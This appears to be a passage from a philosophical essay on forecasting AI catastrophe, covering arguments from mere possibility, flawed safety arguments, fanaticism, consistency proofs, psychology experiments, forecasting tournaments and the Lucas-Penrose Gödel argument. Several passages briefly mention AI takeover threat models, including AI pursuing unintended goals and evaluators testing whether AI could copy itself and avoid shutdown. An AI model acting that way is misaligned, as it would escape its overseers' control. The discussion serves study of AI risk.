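One of Katzav's examples is the ice in Antarctica. Floating ice shelves hold back the ice on land, and if they melt, their loss may expose tall cliffs that collapse under their own weight, exposing more cliffs behind them. In 2016 two researchers used a computer model of ice sheets and shelves to argue that this process could help Antarctica add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. The evidence is still limited and conflicting. Katzav contrasts this with the eruption of a supervolcano by 2100, which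 deserves a low probability because such eruptions are known to be rare. If planners give both events the same low probability, they hide the fact that they understand supervolcano eruptions much better.

The hypercomputing-humans model does not meet Katzav's standard as it stands. An infinite-time Turing machine is a mathematical object, and the model's three suppositions do not describe anything in a brain that could complete infinitely many steps.

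### Hansson's tests for arguments from mere possibility

Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of very small devices. Critics warned of implants that could control people's minds, and supporters promised devices that would clear blocked arteries, but nobody knew whether anyone could build either. Hansson calls reasoning from such possibilities a *mere possibility argument*. In the negative form, the premises are that A can lead to B and that B should not happen, and the conclusion is that nobody should do A. In the positive form, the conclusion is that people should do A because it can lead to something good.

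People sometimes replace an argument from mere possibility with a stronger one when someone challenges it. In Hansson's example, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill replies that newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. The other speaker answers that scientists have shown that about half of smokers die early because of smoking. For many future technologies, nobody has such figures.

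The main problem is that these arguments are unlimited in number. Doing almost anything, or doing nothing, could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities someone happens to have mentioned, and against picking those that support what one already believes. He proposes two tests.

The *test of alternative effects* is to check whether A could just as plausibly have an effect that is at least as important and supports the opposite conclusion. One argument against nanotechnology was that armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. But armies could also use the robots to gather intelligence, which might prevent wars if good intelligence on both sides makes war less likely. Hansson does not settle which argument is better. He thinks the test is useful because it makes people examine their assumptions.

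The *test of alternative causes* is whether B, or something equally bad, is just as plausible without A. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Any useful new technology might do that, including whatever people developed instead, so this is not a reason to reject nanotechnology in particular. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. The prospect of cheap fresh water from the sea is a reason to support research in general, but it does not favour nanotechnology until someone can outline how nanotechnology would provide it.

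The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger offers no benefit comparable to the visitor's life, and he is very unlikely to be shot if he puts the gun down. Most choices about technology, however, have large possible benefits and dangers on both sides.

For arguments that survive, Hansson suggests some signs that a danger is serious: it is new, it has no limits in space or time, or it comes from interfering with a complex system in balance. An AI more intelligent than people would probably show the first two. But in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson warns that unrealistic scenarios can do harm in applied ethics by drawing attention away from more urgent problems.

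### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Possibilities also matter when experts give a number, because the number may rest on a mistake. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that a number this small is not robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

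Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

The total risk of catastrophe is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report gives only the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The first part of the sum is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported risk.

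The formula barely changes a moderate probability. The table applies it to other cases, including the forecaster who gives P1 a credence of 0.6.

| Probability if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Probability if the argument is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About one in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | One in a billion | One in a billion |
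| 60% | 1 in 1,000 | Anything from 0% to 100% | Between 59.94% and 60.04% |

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. After adjusting for how closely different journals are checked, one study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted. Many flawed papers never are. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues distinguish such calculation errors from errors in a model or in the theory behind it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

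Their main case is particle physics. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would produce "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential paper used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw in the argument would be about 0.3%, over a million times the paper's upper limit on the risk.

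The experts had missed a flaw in this important safety argument. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider turned out to be no more dangerous than the experts had thought.

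Ord and colleagues calculated how small the second part of the sum would have to be for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, that part has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that it was.

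Ord and colleagues praised Mangano and Steven Giddings's layered argument. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were stable and neutral, dangerous ones would have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each layer covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Bewertung der Sicherheit von Teilchenkollisionen am LHC* also concluded that the collisions were safe, but Ord and colleagues did not think the latest safety report should settle the question.

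The weak point of the calculation is P(X | not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, which its proponents admit hardly anyone knows how to estimate. Without the safety argument, people still have their other reasons for belief, and those may show that the danger is negligible. A consistent story about a black hole swallowing the planet shows only that this probability is not zero as a matter of logic, and people need their knowledge of physics to say more.

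The formula is most useful against anyone who claims to have proved that AI is safe. Suppose a sceptic reasons that people hypercompute, so AI can never match them, so an AI catastrophe is impossible. If the sceptic is 90% sure of this reasoning and would otherwise accept Carlsmith's original product of 5.1%, the sceptic's total risk estimate should be about 0.5%. The consistency proof does not provide the evidence the sceptic would need to be 90% sure.

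### Consistent stories on both sides

The main difficulty with acting on possibilities alone is that they support conflicting choices. In one consistent story, people build superintelligent AI and it kills them. In another, they build it and it is harmless. In a third, they decide not to build it, and a plague it would have cured kills them. In possibility theory, all three can have degree 1, so the degrees do not help anyone choose between them. Hansson's test of alternative causes gives the same result. In the third story, not building the AI leads to an equally bad outcome, which defeats the first story unless someone can say why the third is less plausible.

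The hypercomputing-humans model does not clearly belong among the harmless possibilities, because a machine that cannot solve the halting problem might still run a weapons system. The model's assumptions are about what people and machines can compute, so adding either "AI destroys humanity" or "AI never harms anyone" creates no contradiction.

One reply is that the stakes are unequal, since extinction would be far worse than wasted precautions. Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which seems to favour precaution. But if every consistent story counts, the worst outcome of precaution is also extinction, as in the story about the plague, so the rule favours neither option. Philosophers who defend precaution usually avoid this problem by restricting which outcomes count. Stephen Gardiner limits them to realistic ones, and Henry Shue calls his own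 condition an "anti-paranoia requirement". Applying either restriction requires evidence about what is realistic.

Another reply is that people can reverse some choices and not others. A government that delays a technology can allow it later, but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a good reason to prefer delay when other things are equal. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, because people who might have been cured will die in the meantime, and a less careful developer may build the system first. Comparing these harms requires knowing roughly how likely they are.

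Planners can also look for a policy that works acceptably in many scenarios, which is close to what Vinge recommended. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes one such method, robust decision-making, which aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. It reduces the need for exact probabilities, but someone still has to choose the scenarios, and no policy works acceptably in every logically consistent scenario.

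The most convincing reply is to ask for a mechanism. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They answered that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Chalmers and Carlsmith do propose a mechanism for an AI catastrophe, in which very capable systems pursue goals that people did not intend. Critics may doubt that it would work, but they can examine each step, and the opposite story does not automatically balance it. However, comparing mechanisms means weighing evidence about which possibilities are more plausible, and a consistency proof does not provide such evidence.

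In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) takes a similar view of Hansson's opposed arguments. Betz calls them weak and preliminary, and suggests that they may be steps towards more complex arguments that will replace them.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Someone could still argue from a bare possibility to a decision by appealing to large stakes. Regularity requires some credence in an AI catastrophe, and if the loss is great enough, even a tiny credence might justify great sacrifices. This resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God, however weak the evidence, because the possible reward is infinite. In a footnote to their 2012 chapter, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello allow that someone who accepts the wager may decide to believe even when the evidence is evenly balanced, but they set the subject aside.

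Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to hold that any certain good, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of some far greater but still finite good. Nick Beckstead and Thomas show how hard this view is to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Their argument starts with a prize that someone is certain to get. Most people would accept a 1% cut in their chance of winning if the prize became vastly better. After 2,062 such trades, the chance is below one in a billion. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, that tiny chance is better than the certain prize.

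Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unwelcome features. A *reckless* theory gives up any sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. A *timid* theory at some step refuses a slight increase in risk, however large the potential gain. The remaining theories allow one option to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Tomi Francis's summary of their paper illustrates the first two features. The timid person runs out of toilet paper because they stay at home in case a car kills them on the way to the shops. The reckless person borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to help pay for a party, in case tomorrow's lottery ticket wins.

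Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism at length in 2022. Bradley Monton had argued in 2019 that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, which stops a stranger from taking all their money by promising them an astronomical reward. But the result depends on whether people apply this rule to each choice separately or to many choices together. Suppose a driver ignores every chance below one in a million, and the chance that a seat belt will save the driver's life on any one trip is one in two million. The driver never wears it, although over 50,000 trips the chance that it would have mattered is about 2.5%. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, makes the related point that it is hard to find a view that rejects the arguments for efforts to protect the long-term future without also rejecting the arguments for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

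Petra Kosonen has studied which form of the rule is most defensible. According to a summary of her paper on the far future, many people doubt that they should prioritize the far future because the case for doing so seems to depend on tiny probabilities. Kosonen argues that the case holds even if people ignore such probabilities.

Most people who worry about AI do not need to take a side in this dispute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the comparison with Pascal by pointing out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". These estimates are rough, but so were those available before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, and people cannot wait for better ones when doing nothing is itself a choice. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% has the same reasons for precaution whether they agree with Monton or Wilkinson. The dispute matters much more to someone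 whose only reason for precaution is that nobody has proved a disaster impossible.

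## How far a coherent story should move a forecast, and how far it does

Readers can use the *likelihood ratio* to calculate how much a consistency proof should change their credence in a hypothesis. The ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a medical test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 9% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 and multiplies the odds of disease by 10. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the observation is equally likely either way.

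For an ideal reasoner who already knows every truth of logic, a consistency proof always has a likelihood ratio of 1. Such a reasoner would already be certain that the story about hypercomputing people contains no contradiction, whether or not people hypercompute. Ordinary people do not know every truth of logic, so they can learn something from the proof.

### Dividing by the chance of consistency

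Let H be a hypothesis and C the statement that H is consistent. A true hypothesis cannot contradict itself, so C is true whenever H is. The probability of "H and C" is therefore just the probability of H, and the usual definition of conditional probability gives:

P(H | C) = P(H and C) / P(C) = P(H) / P(C)

After a proof that H is consistent, the new credence in H is the old credence divided by the probability previously given to H being consistent. Suppose a person's credence in H is 0.01 and they think there is a 0.5 chance that H is consistent. The proof doubles their credence to 0.02. If H had turned out to be contradictory, their credence would have dropped to zero. They thought these two outcomes equally likely, and the average of 0.02 and 0 is the 0.01 they started with.

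Now suppose the same person has a credence of 0.80 in some premise about AI, and H would make that premise false. The premise can be true only if H is false, so their credence in the premise given not-H is 0.80/0.99, or about 0.808. The proof lowers their credence in not-H from 0.99 to 0.98. If the 0.808 stays the same, their credence in the premise falls to 0.98 × 0.808, or about 0.792.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. H begins at 0.01 and the premise at 0.80 in every row.

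| Earlier credence that H is consistent | New credence in H | New credence in the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.8000 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.7999 |
| 0.9 | 0.0111 | 0.799 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.792 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.727 |

The last row applies only to someone who was 90% sure that H contradicted itself. Some eighteenth-century mathematicians were roughly that sure about non-Euclidean geometry. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri published a book that claimed to derive a contradiction from denying the parallel postulate, and a reader who believed him would have learned a great deal from the disc model. Few people can be that sure about hypercomputing humans, because mathematicians have reasoned about machines with oracles since the 1930s without finding a contradiction. Most informed readers therefore belong in the first two rows.

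Another example is the forecaster who gives human-level AI by 2100 a credence of 0.6. If this forecaster gives the hypercomputing-humans model a credence of 0.01, a consistency proof could lower the 0.6 to 0.5 only if the forecaster had been about 94% sure that the model was contradictory.

The proof could have a larger effect by lowering the figure of 0.808. A reader surprised by the proof had missed a gap in one argument for the premise, and might reasonably trust their other arguments a little less. But a critic who had measurements showing that people hypercompute would probably have presented them, so the critic's offering only a consistency proof is weak evidence that no such measurements exist.

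Small losses could also add up over a long argument. Suppose critics produce a countermodel to each of Carlsmith's six premises, and each one lowers the credence in its premise by one part in a thousand. The product is then multiplied by 0.999<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.994, which reduces his estimate from 5.14% to 5.11%. If each premise instead lost the 1% or so that took 0.80 down to 0.792, the estimate would fall to about 4.8%. Even this larger change is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's low and high guesses.

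### Countermodels that multiply while their share shrinks

The number of consistent worlds in which AI never matches people does not determine how likely we are to live in one. A critic could point out that the hypercomputing-humans model is only one of endlessly many such worlds, but the number of countermodels to a claim can grow without limit while the probability of meeting one falls towards zero.

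Random graphs provide an exact example. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which have a line between them. A random graph is made by tossing a fair coin for each pair and drawing a line if it lands heads. A graph with an isolated point, meaning a point with no lines, is a countermodel to the claim that every point has at least one line. With ten points, any particular point is isolated only if nine coins all land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 512. The probability that at least one of the ten points is isolated is therefore at most 10/512, or about 0.02. With 20 points, the upper bound is 20/524,288, or about 0.00004.

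| Points | Possible graphs | Graphs with an isolated point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 256 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 6.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10<sup>57</sup> | 6.0 × 10<sup>52</sup> | 0.004% |

At 20 points there are more countermodels than anyone could ever list, but a person who bet against drawing one would almost never lose.

The same thing happens with a large class of claims about graphs called *first-order* sentences, which can mention individual points and the lines between them, but not sets of points or paths of unlimited length. The zero-one law is the theorem that the share of graphs in which a given first-order sentence is true approaches either 0 or 1 as the number of points grows. *First order complexity of finite random structures* (2024) credits it to Glebskii, Kogan, Liogonkii and Talanov, and independently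 to Ronald Fagin, who also proved it for graphs.

*The random graph* (2013) sketches a proof that every first-order sentence about graphs is either true in almost all large graphs or false in almost all. For any numbers m and n, the proof uses a sentence stating that, whichever m points and n other points one picks, some further point has lines to all of the first group and to none of the second. A large random graph has so many further points that at least one almost certainly fits. Together, these sentences prove or refute any first-order claim about graphs. Any single proof uses only finitely many of them, and any finite number of them hold at once in almost all large graphs. So any claim they prove is true in almost all large graphs, and any claim they refute is false in almost all.

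A critic who draws one graph with an isolated point has proved that the claim can fail, but the drawing does not show whether such graphs are typical or extremely rare. This lesson applies beyond graphs, though the law does not. *The random graph* points out that most interesting properties of graphs are not first-order, including whether every point can be reached from every other along the lines. The law can fail for such properties. For example, the share of graphs with an even number of points alternates between 0 and 1 as points are added, so it approaches neither.

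The result also depends on the coin's odds. If each pair of points among 20 has only a 1 in 20 chance of a line, a typical graph has seven or eight isolated points, and graphs without any are rare. The possible graphs are the same as before, but their probabilities are different. Nobody has a list of possible futures with a known chance for each, so counting the consistent worlds in which AI fails cannot show how probable failure is.

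### Hypotheses that nobody had thought of

The division rule assumes that the forecaster already had a credence in H, but someone who had never thought of H had none to divide. Philosophers and economists use the term *awareness growth* for when a person starts to consider a possibility they had not considered before. This is the best case for letting a mere description change a forecast.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, tried to list everything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, then estimated the chance of a catastrophe from a source they had missed. They rated this category among the most probable. One member was uneasy about this because "Bayesianism breaks down when your categories are imperfect".

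The history of science supports the worry. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence available at the time supported those theories as well as their own. When Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth, someone could have helped him by suggesting that the planet had an unknown source of heat inside it, even without evidence for one.

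How much the forecast should change depends on how the forecaster had divided their credence. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.60 to human-level AI, 0.30 to failure for familiar reasons and 0.10 to failure for some reason they have not thought of. They then hear for the first time the idea that people hypercompute, and give it 0.01. They can take this from the 0.10, which already covered reasons new to them, so human-level AI stays at 0.60.

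A second forecaster gives 0.60 to human-level AI and 0.40 to failure for familiar reasons, leaving nothing for other possibilities. This forecaster has to take the 0.01 from those two credences. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the ratios between the old credences the same. The 0.60 becomes 0.594 and the 0.40 becomes 0.396.

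Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose a detective suspects the butler and the cook equally, then realises that such an old house might have a hidden passage from the kitchen to the study. An intruder might have used it, which is a new hypothesis, but so might the cook, so the detective should now suspect the cook more than the butler. Similarly, a forecaster who discovers one overlooked way for AI to fail may conclude that there are others, and should then set aside more than 0.01.

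A new hypothesis can also deserve high credence immediately if it explains something people already knew. In 1915 Albert Einstein's new theory of gravity gained support as soon as he found that it accounted for a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory had left unexplained for more than fifty years. The hypercomputing-humans model would deserve a similar increase in credence only if it explained something about people or machines better than other hypotheses do.

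The exception applies to this model only in a limited way. People who study the question had already thought of something close to it. In 1950 Turing discussed an objection to machine intelligence based on the limits of computing machines, and Chalmers allowed for brain processes that nobody could emulate. A newcomer who finds the model worth considering learns of the possibility from its description, before reaching the consistency proof.

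### Experiments on imagined outcomes

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined, before the 1976 US presidential election, either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. The experimenter chose what each student imagined, so the exercise gave neither group any information about the voters.

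In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in how many games they predicted the team would win. In both experiments, also asking some of the students to explain the imagined outcome made no further difference. Carroll attributed the effect to the *availability heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge an event more likely when they find it easier to imagine.

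In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed experiments and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argued that this happens because they temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and ask how well it could account for the evidence, and that any task that makes people do this is enough to raise confidence. Consistency proofs involve a similar task, since a reader who follows the proof about hypercomputing people must first suppose that people are infinite-time Turing machines. More recently, Tešić and Hahn also reported that explanations consistently raise confidence, and noted that people find simple explanations easier to believe.

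The effect can change behaviour too. In one experiment, homeowners who imagined themselves watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

However, a strange story may have the opposite effect. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported in 1985 that students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine a disease with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Few people can easily picture a brain that completes infinitely many steps in a second, so the hypercomputing-humans model could leave some readers more confident in AI than before.

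In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account called *support theory*. It holds that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. In one of their experiments, Stanford undergraduates estimated how people in the United States die. One group put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Another group estimated the causes separately, giving heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Naming two diseases raised the estimate for the same set of deaths by 15 percentage points.

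Experts make this mistake too. Tversky and Koehler cited a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in which car mechanics with an average of 15 years of experience estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car would not start. When the list ended with "something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine", the mechanics gave that category a probability of about 0.22. When the researchers divided it into specific faults, such as the ignition and the starter, the probabilities totaled about 0.44, even though the mechanics already knew that ignitions can fail.

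A critic who replaces "AI may fail for some other reason" with a detailed story about hypercomputation makes a similar change to the forecaster's list. The forecaster may then give failure a higher probability, and part of the increase may be justified, since the mechanics' first estimate could have been less accurate than their second. Support theory by itself cannot determine which estimate is better, because it describes how people judge probabilities, not how often cars or AI projects fail.

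Unusual examples can instead make an outcome seem less likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The rare examples apparently drew attention away from common ones such as heart disease. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks about hypercomputation, a very unusual reason for a research programme to fail, may give less thought to running out of money.

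### Considering the opposite

Thinking about a contrary story can also correct an existing bias. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, with opposite results. Without special instructions, students tended to rate the study that supported their view more highly, and both sides' views became more extreme. Telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not help. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

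A consistency proof could serve the same purpose for a reader who had never seriously considered that AI might fail. But a sceptic should put equal effort into imagining how AI succeeds. In later experiments, explaining any alternative outcome, not just the exact opposite, made people's estimates less biased, but only if they found the alternative plausible. Proving that a story is consistent does not make it plausible, so the proof may fail to correct a reader's bias for the same reason that it fails as evidence.

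Listing more alternatives does not always help, either. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently were more confident that the actual outcome had been inevitable than people who had to list two. They apparently took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that there were few alternatives.

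### What months of argument did to AI risk forecasts

These experiments concern elections, diseases and cars. The best evidence about AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge predictions. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked through four stages of discussion and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

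Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian reasoners patiently sifting clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially on questions so far off that nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

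Perhaps the participants had too little time for AI among so many other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for the questions that divided them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

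The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median odds therefore rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments from the project. Someone would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 300 to move from 0.10% to 25%.

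The two groups hardly disagreed about the premise that the hypercomputing-humans model challenges. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would then far surpass people in every relevant area, how often it would have dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

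The sceptics generally doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps help predict the future, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. One reader commented that this difference might come from the positions themselves, because people who expect a break with history cannot simply point to the historical record. The sceptics were still open to evidence. One of the most important questions for both groups was whether evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But FRI expected the answer to one of the best such questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

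This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from various adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Newcomers are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University that heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares on why advanced AI could cause extinction, followed by a discussion in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. The 89 people who answered both surveys gave the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most of the people who changed their answer had not studied the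 subject much. (The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Awareness growth would produce this pattern, because people who have already heard an argument cannot discover it again. The effect Koehler described would also produce it, since newcomers were imagining the catastrophe in detail for the first time. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. It had no comparison group that heard a talk on the other side, the audience had chosen to attend, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The decline among experts comes from only two people.

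Events have not yet settled this dispute. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four tests, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. Experts had given an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%. Someone undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should have multiplied their odds on the experts' view by nearly four after that result alone. But the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the institute found no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk.

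People expect facts about AI's abilities to change their forecasts of danger. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel about catastrophes in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' overall forecasts with those of four leading AI models, which FRI questioned in September 2026.

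| Catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, overall | AI models, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

The rapid scenario is close to P1 coming true within four years, and the experts think a catastrophe this century would be five times as likely in that scenario as in the slow scenario. Eight weeks of argument changed the sceptics' odds by a factor of 1.2, though the two studies involved different people and different disasters. The panel's figures also describe what people expect they would believe in a hypothetical situation, and they may change their minds less if it happens.

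The AI models' forecasts also depend on AI progress. FRI asked each model to predict the best score on an index of AI abilities six months later, then to assume a high score, one it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the models' combined forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

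## Whether human thought goes beyond what a Turing machine can compute

The hypercomputing-humans model should affect a forecast only to the extent that we have reason to think it describes real people. A few philosophers and scientists have argued that people hypercompute, and the best-known arguments start from a theorem about the limits of proof.

### The Gödel arguments of Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it cannot settle some arithmetical questions. For any such system, he could construct a sentence G that amounts to "This system does not prove G." If the system proved G, it could also prove that it proves G, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore never proves G, so G is true.

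The philosopher John Lucas used this theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a mathematician can prove exactly what some machine M can prove.
2. M corresponds to a formal system, so if M is consistent, there is a true sentence G that M cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something M cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

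Critics reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* M is consistent, and M can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that M is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Lucas's argument therefore works only if people can know that all their own mathematical reasoning is consistent, by some means unavailable to M.

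Nobody has shown that people know this, and they have been wrong about it before. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on logical axioms that seemed sound to him, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction. In a 1951 passage that Rapaport quotes in *Will AI Succeed?*, Turing wrote that a mathematician's danger of error is an "unavoidable corollary" of sometimes finding an entirely new method. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit a machine that makes mistakes, because the theorem applies only to consistent systems.

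Defenders can reply that the argument concerns an ideal mathematician who eventually corrects every error. But P1 requires an AI system to match real people, and what an ideal mathematician could do is not evidence about what real people can do.

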